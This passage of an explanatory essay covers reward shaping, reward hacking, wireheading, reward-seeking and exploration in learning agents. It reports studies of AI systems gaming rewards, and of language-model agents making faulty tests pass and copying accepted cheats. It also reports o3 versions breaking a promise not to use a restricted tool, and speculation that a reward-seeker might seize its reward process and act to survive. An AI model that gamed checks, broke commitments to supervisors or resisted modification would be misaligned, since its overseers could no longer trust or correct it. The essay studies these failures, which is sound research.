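Designers still have to choose a potential. Ideally, each state's potential would be the total reward the agent could expect from that state if it acted optimally, but a designer who knew those values would have little need to train the agent. Ng and colleagues tried rough estimates. On a grid where each attempted move succeeds about 80 percent of the time, they used minus the distance to the goal, divided by 0.8. In a task where the agent had to pick up numbered flags in order, they based the potential on how many flags it already had. The agent's state includes that number, so, unlike the boat with its targets, the agent can't be rewarded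 again for the same progress by returning to a flag.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Unless the designer knows more about the world, any added reward that doesn't come from a potential may make an inferior policy the best one. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) proves that this holds even if the designer knows that some moves are impossible, provided that different actions could lead to the different next states that remain possible.

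Jenner and colleagues also make precise a parallel with physics. In a conservative force field such as gravity, the energy needed to move an object depends only on where it starts and ends. A hiker who returns to her starting point has climbed exactly as far as she has descended. Jenner and colleagues call a reward function conservative if all endless routes from the same start have the same discounted total, and they prove that these are exactly the rewards that come from a bounded potential. Because of discounting, two finite routes with the same start and end are guaranteed the same total only if they also have the same length. The bicycle's reward was not conservative, because riding in a circle earned reward on half the way and lost none on the other half.

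Potential-based shaping preserves whatever behavior the original reward function makes optimal, so it can't fix a bad reward function. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes the points in CoastRunners as a shaping reward that wasn't potential-based. This is fair if finishing the race was the real task. But if all the program's reward had come from a potential, every course of action would have earned the same total and the program would have had no reason to race, so the designers would also have had to reward finishing.

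### A race in which laps and loops pay the same

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) reduces CoastRunners to a board small enough to analyze by hand. The track in its Boat Race is a ring of eight cells, where corners alternate with arrow tiles that point clockwise. The agent loses 1 point for each step and gains 3 for entering an arrow tile in the direction of its arrow. A separate score, hidden from the agent, measures clockwise minus counterclockwise progress.

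A full lap takes eight steps and crosses four arrow tiles. It earns 4 × 3 − 8 = 4 points, or 0.5 per step. The agent can also step onto one arrow tile and back off repeatedly. Each repetition takes two steps and earns 3 − 2 = 1 point, also 0.5 per step.

Starting from a corner, both ways of driving earn +2, −1, +2, −1 and so on, so they have the same value at every discount factor, as well as the same average. Both are cycles, and neither is a mistake when judged by the visible reward.

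Leike and colleagues remark that one way to understand the problem is that the visible reward is not potential-based. However, the hidden score doesn't come from a potential on the boat's position either, since a full lap returns the boat to its starting point with a higher score. Someone who wants the boat to complete laps wants a full loop to earn reward. The visible reward fails because it rewards going forward but doesn't subtract that reward when the boat reverses. The bicycle reward had the same problem. A penalty of 3 for backing off an arrow tile would leave the reward for laps at 0.5 per step and reduce the reward for stepping on and off a tile to −1 per step.

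Both behaviors earn the same visible reward, so something else has to determine which one an agent learns. The two learning programs that Leike and colleagues trained, A2C and Rainbow, both went back and forth instead of completing the race. In *Traversing the Solution Space of Neural Networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026) instead trained ten neural networks on the hidden score, and all ten learned to drive laps. The researchers then changed each network's weights in small steps to make its behavior as different as possible while keeping the visible reward about the same. Three of the ten ended up stepping on and off a single tile.

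In June 2026, Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, reported how four language models handled Boat Race. They showed each model the board as text and listed the possible moves, but did not explain the goal or the rewards. They also ran one of the models with an explicit instruction to complete laps. In the 50 steps allowed, both laps and stepping on and off can earn about 25 visible points, but only laps can raise the hidden score to about 50. The averages over 100 episodes were:

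| Model | Visible reward | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | −19.0 | −14.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 9.4 | 12.7 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | −19.9 | −9.1 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct, told to complete laps | 6.8 | 22.0 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 24.1 | 48.4 |

Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which reasons at length before it moves, drove almost perfect laps without being told to. GPT-5-mini sometimes fell into the loop. In one episode it moved back and forth between two cells from about step 36 on, even though it noted in its written reasoning that it had been oscillating.

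Without a stated goal, Qwen3-235B-Instruct seems to have driven aimlessly, although Çağatan and Zhao call its behavior "a clear exploit". It lost 50 points over fifty steps, so its total of −20 means it entered only about ten arrow tiles in the right direction, whereas a model exploiting the reward efficiently would have entered 25. Stating the goal helped a great deal, but the model still made less than half of the possible progress, so it also lacked skill.

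Training on the visible reward did produce the exploit in smaller Qwen2.5 models. Çağatan and Zhao trained models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters and found the back-and-forth loop at every size. The two largest reached a visible reward of about 22 and a hidden score near 0, although a limited budget stopped the 14-billion-parameter run early. Çağatan and Zhao attribute the loop to a failure of exploration, because the models never tried a full lap. But a lap would have earned no more visible reward than the loop, so training on that reward would not have favored laps even if the models had tried both.

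Revising its approach can even lead an agent to abandon a rewarding cycle. Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, told language models the scoring rule, and by default they drove laps, which earned 10 points in 20 steps and was already the best policy under that rule. In one experiment, the models rewrote their own instructions after every three runs, based on the reward they had earned. Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually ended up driving mostly the wrong way, and its median visible reward fell to −5. Gallego calls this reward hacking, but the visible reward fell along with the hidden score. The prompt may have contributed, since it asked the model to identify dangerous moves while reporting that none had triggered a warning.

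### How much reward hacking goes in circles

The circling boat is a famous case of reward hacking, but many other cases involve no cycle. Krakovna and colleagues had collected around 60 examples of reward hacking by 2020. In one of them, researchers wanted an agent to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent flipped the red block over instead. In another gridworld by Leike and colleagues, the agent can take a shortcut across a forbidden tile when its supervisor is absent. The shortcut gains it a few points, and the episode ends when it reaches the goal.

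Whether an exploit becomes a loop depends largely on whether the agent can earn the reward repeatedly in one episode. A language model that writes code often gets its reward for finishing a program that passes a set of tests, and it gains nothing by passing the same tests again.

Such a shortcut can still become common among agents. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. The agents received programming problems that each had one faulty test, so no correct program could pass all the tests. Vaid told them not to use tricks such as writing special code for the test's inputs, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass.

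Most of the experiments used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's work, 94 percent of agents cheated after seeing that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, compared with 4 percent of those who had seen only honest work. The rule for accepting work mattered even when agents had no example to copy. When Vaid told lone agents that the system accepted code that passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and weren't told this.

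Rejecting a cheat didn't reliably stop it from spreading. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record cheated too. In networks of 256 agents with one planted cheater, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. Claude Opus 5.5 was an exception, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat.

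Although the same kind of trick appeared all over the network, the agents were not repeating a loop. Each submission was a separate attempt at a problem, and in the first experiment every agent that cheated wrote original code to do it.

The habit also depended heavily on what the agent could see. On a new problem in the same conversation, 70 percent of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 percent of agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39 and 32 percent. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

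Every model in these experiments had fixed weights, so any goals a model had were the same whether it rarely cheated or nearly always did. A fixed goal therefore can't by itself explain why its cheating rate varied so much. Vaid recommends that systems accept code only after it passes hidden tests, which would change the check but not the models.

### Is the fixed reward to blame?

If the targets in CoastRunners did not reappear after being hit, the lagoon would soon run out of points. Under the same scoring rule, the program could then raise its score only by hitting targets elsewhere on the course, so the fixed reward alone does not explain why the boat circled in the lagoon.

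Changing the content of the reward also works. A large enough reward for finishing would end the circling, and so would a bicycle reward that subtracted as much for riding away from the goal as it added for riding toward it. Each of these rewards is as fixed as the one it replaces. OpenAI suggested having the program imitate human players, letting people judge its runs, or using many similar games to infer that the point of a race is to finish. All of these change what the program learns to pursue without requiring it to revise its own goal.

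Fixing an agent's goal does affect how long a mistake in it lasts. Leike and colleagues point out that an agent has a reason to overcome anything that makes reward harder to get, such as unfamiliar conditions, but no reason to correct a faulty reward function. Greater skill may make the problem worse. Krakovna and colleagues warn that a very good learning algorithm might find an intricate exploit that a poorer one would miss. Being able to change its goal would have helped the program in CoastRunners only if it had adopted the goal of finishing the race, and nothing in its score favored that goal over any other.

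## Goals that can be met by doing nothing or by fooling the sensor

The boat in CoastRunners kept circling because the points it collected kept reappearing. An agent can also stop, either because it has achieved its goal or because the goal has an easy solution that the designer overlooked, such as hiding from the world or tampering with the sensor that measures success.

### Goals that can be completed

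*AI Alignment*, a talk from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes an advanced agent that has to fill a cauldron. Its utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, gives 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. The agent has a reason to keep acting after it fills the cauldron, because it can never be completely sure that the cauldron is full, and any increase in the probability that it is full raises the agent's expected utility.

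Suppose an agent fills a bucket under the same rule and is then 90 percent sure it succeeded. It can check the bucket and top it up if necessary, and each check removes nine tenths of the remaining doubt.

| Check | Chance of success before | Chance after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.09 |
| Second | 0.99 | 0.999 | 0.009 |
| Third | 0.999 | 0.9999 | 0.0009 |

If checking doesn't reduce utility, the agent always gains by checking once more, so it checks forever. If each check reduces utility by 0.001, the agent checks twice and stops, because a third check would gain only 0.0009. The two agents have slightly different goals, since only one loses utility by checking, but neither goal changes. Whether an agent stops depends on how much doubt remains and how much utility it would lose by reducing that doubt.

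Both agents have settled. An agent that values only a full bucket has no better use for its time than endless checking, even if that looks compulsive. It would be stuck if it kept reading a broken gauge when a different instrument would reduce its doubt. A capable agent would notice this, so a small remaining doubt could also lead it to build more gauges, store spare water or guard the bucket.

An agent can be certain it has met a goal that concerns only what it observes. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) defines a goal-seeking agent of this kind, which gets a utility of 1 when it reaches its goal and can reach it only once. After that, every action is worth zero to it. The paper's agents break ties by taking the alphabetically first action, so this one would repeat a single action forever. The repetition comes from the tie-breaking rule, and choosing actions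 at random would serve the goal equally well.

### The dark room

According to the free energy principle, a theory developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, living things act to minimize surprise. The surprise of an observation is −log₂ p, where p is the probability a creature's model of the world assigned to it. An observation with a probability of 1/8 carries 3 bits of surprise, and one that was certain to occur carries none. Critics object that a creature with this aim should find a dark, silent room and stay there, since nothing unexpected would happen to it.

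In *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (2012), Friston, Thornton and Clark debate the objection. Friston replies that surprise depends on what a creature expects, and that a creature adapted to a rich environment will find a dark room surprising. Suppose an animal's model gives darkness a probability of 1/1000 and divides the rest equally among eight daytime scenes. Each moment in the dark then carries about 10 bits of surprise and each moment outside about 3, so an animal that minimizes surprise will leave the room.

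This reply works only if the animal doesn't get used to the dark. An agent that learns what to expect from experience might estimate the probability of darkness as (n + 1)/(n + 2) after n dark moments and no others. After 99 dark moments, the next one carries about 0.014 bits of surprise, so this agent, whose standards adapt, has no reason to leave and gets stuck. The animal leaves because it has an expectation that experience doesn't revise, and that expectation works much like a fixed goal.

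The adaptable agent has settled. An animal that starved in the room would have been stuck, because its own expectations favored the food outside.

Treating goals as expectations raises further problems. *The Problems with Prediction* describes the dark room problem as several related concerns. One is that a theory covering everything a creature does may have no empirical content, because a theorist could explain almost any behavior by choosing suitable expectations. Another is whether theorists can specify which surroundings a creature acts to reach and explain why these are not the dark room. A third is why a creature that seeks what it expects would ever explore.

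In *SMiRL*, Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2021) built adaptable agents. Each agent estimates how likely each state is from the states it has seen so far in the episode, and its reward is the logarithm of the new state's estimated probability. Because this reward depends on past states, the agent also receives a summary of its current estimate, much as a reward machine adds memory to the state.

In an empty room, an agent whose fixed goal is to avoid anything new could do no better than sit still. Berseth and colleagues instead put such agents in worlds that change if left alone, where avoiding novelty takes skill. In Tetris, for example, the pieces soon pile up into unfamiliar patterns unless the player clears rows, which keeps the board looking much the same. With no reward for playing well, the agents learned to clear rows in Tetris and to dodge fireballs in the shooting game Doom, and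 a simulated humanoid learned to keep its balance.

An agent that seeks predictable images could get them with little effort by closing its eyes. In *Information is Power*, Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues (2021) instead rewarded agents for certainty about the state of the world, including what was out of view. Ignoring a moving object would leave an agent uncertain about the object's location, and the agents learned to find such objects and bring them under control.

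### The noisy television

An agent can also stop because it seeks surprise. Researchers who want a program to explore often reward it for errors in predicting what it will see next. New places give high reward at first, but the reward fades as the agent's predictions improve, so it moves on.

If an agent's reward is its squared prediction error, the reward from a random source never fades. For example, a screen might have one pixel that turns black (0) or white (1) with equal probability at every step. The prediction with the lowest expected squared error is 0.5, which is off by 0.5 every time, so the reward stays at 0.25. A corridor that the agent has learned to predict perfectly gives 0. The agent therefore does best by watching the screen, even if it has learned that the pixel is random.

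In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) tested this in a three-dimensional maze. They added a television that the agents could switch to a random channel. The television greatly slowed the agents' progress toward the maze's goal, although some learned to reach it consistently with enough time.

Randomness in the agent's own movements can have the same effect. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda et al., 2018) describes an agent in *Montezuma's Revenge* that kept crossing back and forth between two rooms. The game sometimes repeated the agent's previous action instead of the one it chose, so near the boundary the agent could not predict which room it would see next. The prediction error never went away, so the agent kept getting rewarded for it.

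Judged by their reward, the television watcher and the agent at the boundary have settled. Anyone who wanted them to explore would call them stuck. Several remedies keep the reward rule fixed but change what it measures:

- Burda and colleagues' remedy uses a network with random weights that never change, which converts each image into a list of numbers. A second network learns to reproduce those numbers, and its error is the reward. The agent no longer has to guess the next image, so randomness in what follows creates no permanent error. A television that keeps showing truly new images could still hold the agent's attention for a long time.
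- Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, train several predictors and reward the agent where their predictions differ. With the random pixel, all the predictors eventually settle on 0.5, so they agree and the reward disappears.
- Designers can also reward the agent for improving its predictions instead of for making errors.

### The delusion box

An agent that can alter its own inputs can give itself the observations it would get from a dark room or a television without finding either one. Ring and Orseau model this with a "delusion box", a device between the world and the agent's senses that the agent can program to replace its observations with any others. The box represents any tampering with a sensor or reward signal, which is often called wireheading.

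Ring and Orseau ask which agents would use the box. They start from AIXI, an idealized agent that considers every computable world consistent with its experience. No computer could run such an agent, but it shows what a goal recommends when intelligence is no obstacle. They compare four versions that differ in what they value and in how they weigh the future:

| Agent | What it wants | What it does with the box |
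|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | A high reward signal | Sets the signal to its maximum |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that count as success | Produces those observations |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its inputs | Produces a predictable sequence |
| Knowledge-seeking | Observations that rule out possible worlds | Does not use it consistently |

The reinforcement-learning agent's choice depends on how likely it thinks it is that the box exists. Let P be that probability, let rewards run from 0 to 1, and let r̄ be the average reward the agent expects if the box exists but it doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least P per step. Leaving it alone is worth at most Pr̄ + (1 − P), even if the agent would get full reward in every world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box at the latest when

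P > 1/(2 − r̄).

An agent with r̄ = 0.5 will use the box once it is two-thirds sure that the box exists. An agent that already does well, with r̄ = 0.9, may wait until it is about 91 percent sure.

The goal-seeking agent can prefer faking success even when faking is much less likely to work, because its utility halves with each step of delay. If faking success takes 1 step and real success takes 11, the fake yields 2¹⁰ times as much utility, so about a one in a thousand chance of it working is enough for the agent to choose it.

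The knowledge-seeking agent has no use for the box, because it already knows what program it put there and learns more from the world outside. But it also prefers inputs it can't predict, so it might keep watching a noisy television. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) defines a successor whose goal is to learn which world it is in. This agent doesn't seek random noise, because noise doesn't help it learn that.

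The three agents that use the box have settled on it because nothing could give them more of what they want, but they won't necessarily be idle. Ring and Orseau also consider worlds that can overwrite the agent's program. Under certain conditions, a reinforcement-learning agent with a delusion box then behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive. Its reward is always at the maximum while its program is intact, so it can gain more only by surviving longer. A goal-seeking agent might likewise try to secure a safe place to use the box by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating. Keeping the signal constant could therefore take a lot of varied work.

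An agent that only wants to survive can also get stuck. Suppose an action once caused the world to delete the agent's program for a step. The agent may never try that action again, even if it has become harmless and would now reveal something useful for survival.

### Goals about the signal and goals about the world

An agent with a different fixed goal can refuse the box. Suppose one agent wants the gauge on a bucket to read "full", and another wants the bucket to be full. Both correctly predict that jamming the gauge would leave the bucket empty and the gauge reading "full". The first agent gives this outcome a utility of 1, so it jams the gauge. The second gives it a utility of 0, so it fetches water and uses the gauge only as evidence about the bucket.

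This approach computes utility from the agent's model of the world instead of from its observations. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, which draws on work by Bill Hibbard, recommends it as the natural way to avoid wireheading but notes that the agent needs an accurate model. Someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves trying to dry their hair. An agent that wrongly believes its bucket is full may stand idle beside an empty one. That agent is stuck, because it doesn't know that fetching water would serve its goal.

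### Do trained agents want reward?

Ring and Orseau assume that their reinforcement-learning agent wants reward. Turner argued in 2022 that training need not produce such an agent, because reward strengthens whatever behavior led to it. Similarly, breeding only the tamest foxes produces tame foxes, even though no fox wanted to be selected. An agent that learned to care about clearing litter might avoid a button that delivered reward, since pressing it could train the agent to press buttons instead.

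It is hard to tell from good behavior alone whether a model is pursuing its grader's approval, because a model that wants to help its users will usually satisfy the grader too. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives more detail on the o3 experiments with invented documents. The researchers first tried teaching a model the preferences of a single authority, such as the grader or the law, but this failed. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favored a certain coding style, concluded that the leadership must agree, and adopted the style. Giving two authorities opposing preferences removed this ambiguity.

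One test put honesty in conflict with finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but it needed the tool to complete its work. The table shows how often versions of o3 from two stages of training broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewards completion | Believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
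| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

According to the documents shown to the model in each case, OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite. The late version was therefore very honest when it thought the grader wanted honesty, and very dishonest otherwise. The result was similar in a test that pressured the model to falsify regulatory reports.

Højmark and colleagues also checked their method on a model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained to cheat on tests. This model's coding style followed the grader's supposed preference more than the unmodified model's did, with a gap of 86 percentage points compared with 33. A second, weaker cheater changed much less.

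These results are direct evidence that training can make a model's behavior depend on what it thinks earns reward. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate the effect with Olmo 3 but did not find it. Olmo 3 is an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on automatically checked tasks.

Training may explain such differences between models. Suppose a model reasons about its grader in 10 percent of its attempts and succeeds in 80 percent of those, compared with 60 percent of its other attempts. If each round of training makes an approach more common in proportion to its success, the odds that the model reasons about its grader grow by a third per round. After ten rounds, it does so in about 66 percent of attempts. But if its other attempts become equally successful after three rounds, the share stops growing at about 21 percent.

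In the more elaborate model of this kind in *Physics of RL*, varied training can prolong the advantage of reasoning about graders. Such reasoning may help on many kinds of task, so the agent practices it on all of them, but it practices each specialized method only occasionally. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, provides a formal framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more common and tests it on several training setups.

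Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of a family of motives that all lead to the highest possible reward, and says it is far from certain that any of them will arise. Training may also produce well-intentioned models that score nearly as well.

Seeking a grader's approval doesn't make a model repetitive either. The late version of o3 broke or kept its promise depending on what it thought the grader wanted, so its behavior could vary as much as graders' preferences do. Højmark and colleagues think an extreme reward-seeker might try to seize the reward process itself, which would amount to using the delusion box. A model that wanted approval for its own sake could then stay in that state and act only to ensure its survival. But if it wanted approval in order to avoid modification, it would no longer need approval once nobody could modify it, and would pursue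 whatever goal it had been protecting.

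## Agents that stop exploring too soon

The man who eats at the same café every day may be stuck because he has never tried the one next door. Trying it would mean risking a worse lunch. If he does try it and gets a bad meal, he may never go back, even if the meal was a fluke. Researchers call it exploration when an agent tries options to learn about them, and exploitation when it uses the best option it knows so far. Even an agent that weighs its options perfectly can permanently give up on a better one after an unlucky result.

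### How one failure can end the search

The standard model of this choice is the two-armed bandit, named after the slot machine. At each step an agent picks one of two arms, and each arm gives a reward of 1 with its own fixed probability and 0 otherwise. In the simplest version, the agent knows the first arm's probability and can learn about the second arm only by trying it.

In *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, Rothschild (1974) applied the model to a seller who doesn't know how customers respond to different prices. Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010), in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, report his finding that if the seller discounts future profits, even the best possible policy can settle on the worse price and stay there forever.

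Suppose the known arm pays 55 percent of the time, the discount factor is 0.9, and the agent starts out thinking that every success rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely for the unknown arm. The best policy gives each arm a number, the Gittins index, and always picks the arm with the highest one. An arm's index is the rate a known arm would have to pay for the agent to be indifferent between the two. Katehakis and Derman (1985), in *Computing Optimal Sequential Allocation Rules In Clinical Trials*, computed such indices for doctors choosing between treatments. Converted to rates per step, some of their values are:

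| Discount factor | Before any trial | After one success | After one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.38 |
| 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

With a discount factor of 0.9, the unknown arm starts with an index of 0.70, so the agent tries it. One failure lowers the index to 0.50, which is less than 0.55, and the agent goes back to the known arm. It never tries the unknown arm again, because an arm's index changes only when the agent uses that arm.

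If the unknown arm succeeds 80 percent of the time, it fails on the first try one time in five. The agent may also abandon this better arm a little later, for example after one success and two failures, which raises the total chance of abandoning it to about one in four.

A short calculation shows why the agent is right to give up after one failure. Using the known arm forever is worth 0.55/(1 − 0.9) = 5.5. The agent now expects the unknown arm to pay only a third of the time, and a second failure would certainly make it stop. Suppose, generously, that a success would reveal the arm's true rate at once, so that the agent could use whichever arm was better from then on. That knowledge would be worth about 6.206 on average, so trying again would be worth

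1/3 + 0.9 × (1/3 × 6.206 + 2/3 × 5.5) ≈ 5.495,

which is still slightly less than 5.5.

The agent is stuck in the sense that a better arm is available, but it made no error given what it knew, because no other policy would earn more on average by its own goal. Before the first try, there is about a 10 percent chance that the unknown arm is better than the known one but fails immediately, and the agent runs that risk even under the best policy.

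In 1992, Jeffrey Banks and Rangarajan Sundaram proved more generally that whenever the best policy for a discounted bandit picks an arm, it has a positive probability of picking that arm at every step from then on. The survey *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019) cites work by F. P. Kelly that divides the best discounted policy into three stages. The agent first gathers information, then gradually shifts toward exploitation, and finally uses the same arm every time.

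### Patience and continued exploration

An impatient agent may never explore. If its discount factor is 0.5 and the known arm gives a reward 60 percent of the time, it will never try the unknown arm, although that arm has a 40 percent chance of being better. Patience raises the index because the agent has longer to benefit from a good discovery. *A Note on the Equivalence of Upper Confidence Bounds* (2019) shows that for sufficiently patient agents, an arm's index measures the highest average reward still plausible for that arm.

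An agent that doesn't discount and has an endless future can be sure of finding the better arm only if it keeps trying both. But exploring forever isn't enough to do well. In 1952 Herbert Robbins studied an agent that stays with an arm after a success and switches after a failure. With arms that succeed 80 and 55 percent of the time, this agent would use the better one for about 69 percent of its steps and average a reward of about 0.72 per step. The discounting agent does slightly better, with a long-run average of 0.74, even though it gets stuck on the worse arm about one time in four.

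A better approach is to explore less and less often without ever stopping. One popular rule picks the arm with the highest value of

average reward so far + √(α ln(t + 1)/n),

where t counts all steps so far, n counts the times the agent has used that arm, and α sets the size of the bonus. The bonus for a neglected arm keeps growing, so the agent eventually comes back to it. The survey found that α = 0.18 worked about best in its experiments. With that value, and no bonus for the arm whose rate is already known, the agent in the example would retry the failed arm after about five steps.

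### Learning nothing from endless results

An agent can also stop learning while it keeps receiving new results. In one of Harrison and colleagues' examples, a seller knows that the probability of a sale at price p is either 1.4 − 0.9p or 0.8 − 0.3p, but not which. The best price is about 0.78 in the first case and 1.33 in the second. At a price of 1, the probability is 0.5 under both formulas, so the seller can't learn which is correct, however many customers buy or refuse.

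Suppose the seller always chooses the price with the highest expected revenue from the next customer. If it comes to assign probability 2/3 to the second formula, that price is exactly 1. From then on, its belief and its price never change. It earns 0.5 per customer, although it could earn 0.544 or 0.533 if it knew which formula was true.

This seller ignores the future value of information, but planning ahead doesn't always help. Harrison and colleagues credit Andrew McLennan with showing in 1984 that a seller who plans perfectly but discounts the future can also converge on an uninformative price. They then describe two modified versions of the short-sighted policy in which the seller still wants only revenue. With either version, the seller's total expected loss relative to what a seller who knew the truth from the start would earn never exceeds a fixed limit, however many customers arrive.

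### Beliefs that frighten an agent into one action

In a bandit problem, the agent can always try the other arm later. In more general environments, an action may have permanent consequences, and an agent that avoids an action because it predicts permanent harm may never find out whether its prediction was correct.

Suppose an agent earns a reward of 0.3 per step by standing still and would earn 1 per step by taking another action. The agent is 80 percent sure that doing anything except standing still will reduce its reward to zero forever. It therefore expects at most 0.2 per step from moving, so it stands still. While it does, it observes the same things whether or not moving would have that effect, so it remains 80 percent sure no matter how long it waits.

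Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that even AIXI, the idealized agent that considers every computable world, can stop exploring too soon. AIXI initially gives more weight to worlds that a shorter computer program can describe, but a program's length depends on the programming language. Leike and Hutter showed how to choose a language that gives great weight to a world that punishes any departure from a chosen policy, such as repeating one action forever. AIXI then follows that policy for as long as it expects more than a small amount of reward from doing so.

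A more sensible starting belief, or prior, doesn't remove the problem entirely. Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that for any fixed prior, there are worlds in which an agent like AIXI never comes to behave optimally. Roughly, the agent eventually judges that exploring is likely to lose more reward than it gains, and stops. It then can't tell whether it is in another possible world that looks exactly the same up to that moment, but where the neglected action later becomes the better one.

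Thompson sampling, which William R. Thompson proposed in 1933, is one way to avoid this problem. The agent draws one hypothesis at random, with probabilities that match its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true, and then draws again. In the bandit example, after one failure the agent has about a 20 percent chance of drawing a success rate above 0.55 for the unknown arm, so it retries the arm about one step in five until new results change its beliefs. The frightened agent would also move about one time in five, and if nothing terrible happened, it would abandon the frightening hypothesis.

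In 2016 Leike, Tor Lattimore, Orseau and Hutter proved that, in a very broad range of worlds, an agent that uses Thompson sampling eventually does as well, on average, as is possible from the situation it is already in. If the punishment is real, the agent will sooner or later trigger it and get no reward from then on. The result still holds, because no agent could get any reward from that situation.

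Thompson sampling changes how an agent chooses without changing its goal. But an agent that heavily discounts future rewards has a reason to reject it. By the agent's own beliefs, each return to the failed arm lowers its expected reward, and exploring helps only if those beliefs are wrong. The fixed goal helps keep the agent stuck when it includes this discounting, since a more patient agent would keep testing for longer. Trials that sacrifice less reward, or better initial beliefs, can also get the agent unstuck without changing its goal.

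### Would a paperclip maximizer get bored?

People often get bored with something they have done too many times and try something else. Yudkowsky (2009) argued in *In Praise of Boredom* that an intelligent agent with a fixed goal would not need anything like boredom, and people have disputed the point since.

Yudkowsky imagines a paperclip maximizer that divides its resources between searching for better methods and making paperclips. It searches a great deal at first, but as improvements become harder to find, it shifts resources from searching to making paperclips by the best method it knows, "over and over and over again". Evolution may have given people boredom to make them explore, but people now have a steady supply of new experiences as one of their terminal goals. An agent without that goal would have no reason to seek more novelty than its search requires.

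*In Praise of Boredom* accepts some repetition. No one should get bored with breathing, or with changing their beliefs when the evidence changes. A chess program runs the same code for every move, but each game looks new to the player. The essay says people should seek novelty at a level between these two, in activities that can still teach them something.

Tim Tyler, a commenter on the essay, replied that boredom is useful to any optimizer. He argued that an efficient searcher avoids sampling the same region repeatedly, and that this is the main behavioral sign of boredom. In his view, the paperclip maximizer stops searching only because the example assumes it has nothing left to find. Yudkowsky answered in a later interview that even the ideal balance of exploration and exploitation would lead to a future that people would find boring and worthless. Tyler objected that Yudkowsky had given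 little argument for this.

Commenters on the forum LessWrong later debated whether the search would ever run out. One, a mathematician, doubted that any single strategy "solves the universe", even for an agent that cares only about paperclips. Some mathematical problems are undecidable, meaning that no general method solves every case, so a maximizer that needed to solve such problems would always have new work. Another commenter replied that an agent can often avoid the hard cases, and that while weak players have few coherent strategies and average players have many, perfect players may all use the same one. For example, working out the fastest way through a video game can be fascinating, but afterward the player only repeats it. The first commenter answered that a maximizer surrounded by intelligent rivals would have to stay intelligent itself.

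The theorems support Yudkowsky's prediction that search takes up a shrinking share of an agent's effort. Consider a trial with T patients and two treatments that doctors know nothing about at first. If the doctors split the first N patients evenly between the treatments and then give everyone else the one that did better, the best N is about √(2T). As T grows, they should experiment on more patients in total but a smaller share of them. With 10,000 patients, they should experiment on about 141, or 1.4 percent, and with a million, about 1,414, or 0.14 percent.

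A very long future can still justify an enormous amount of research. If a factory loses a day's output to a day of research and has a million days of production ahead, the research is worthwhile when it raises output by more than about one part in a million. A maximizer with billions of years left would keep looking for improvements far too small to matter to a human company.

The theorems also support part of Tyler's reply. Tranos and Proutiere's theorem implies that an agent that has to learn its rewards generally has to keep trying other actions to do well in every possible world. If the success rates can change, the agent also has to recheck options it rejected long ago.

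But this need to explore is not much like human boredom. Donald Berry proved in 1972 that in a standard two-armed bandit with a known number of steps, if the best policy picks an arm and that arm succeeds, the policy picks it again (except possibly at the very end, where the arms may tie), so success is never a reason to switch. A person who tires of a favorite dish because it was good again today values variety itself. Some designers build a similar preference into search programs by rewarding novelty. Whether a future without that kind of variety would be worthless depends on what one values, so no theorem about efficient search can settle it.

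As an agent runs out of useful things to learn, Tyler's argument gets weaker and Yudkowsky's gets stronger. The bandit results apply to a fixed set of arms, so they don't show how soon a real-world agent would run out.

### Language-model agents that settle early

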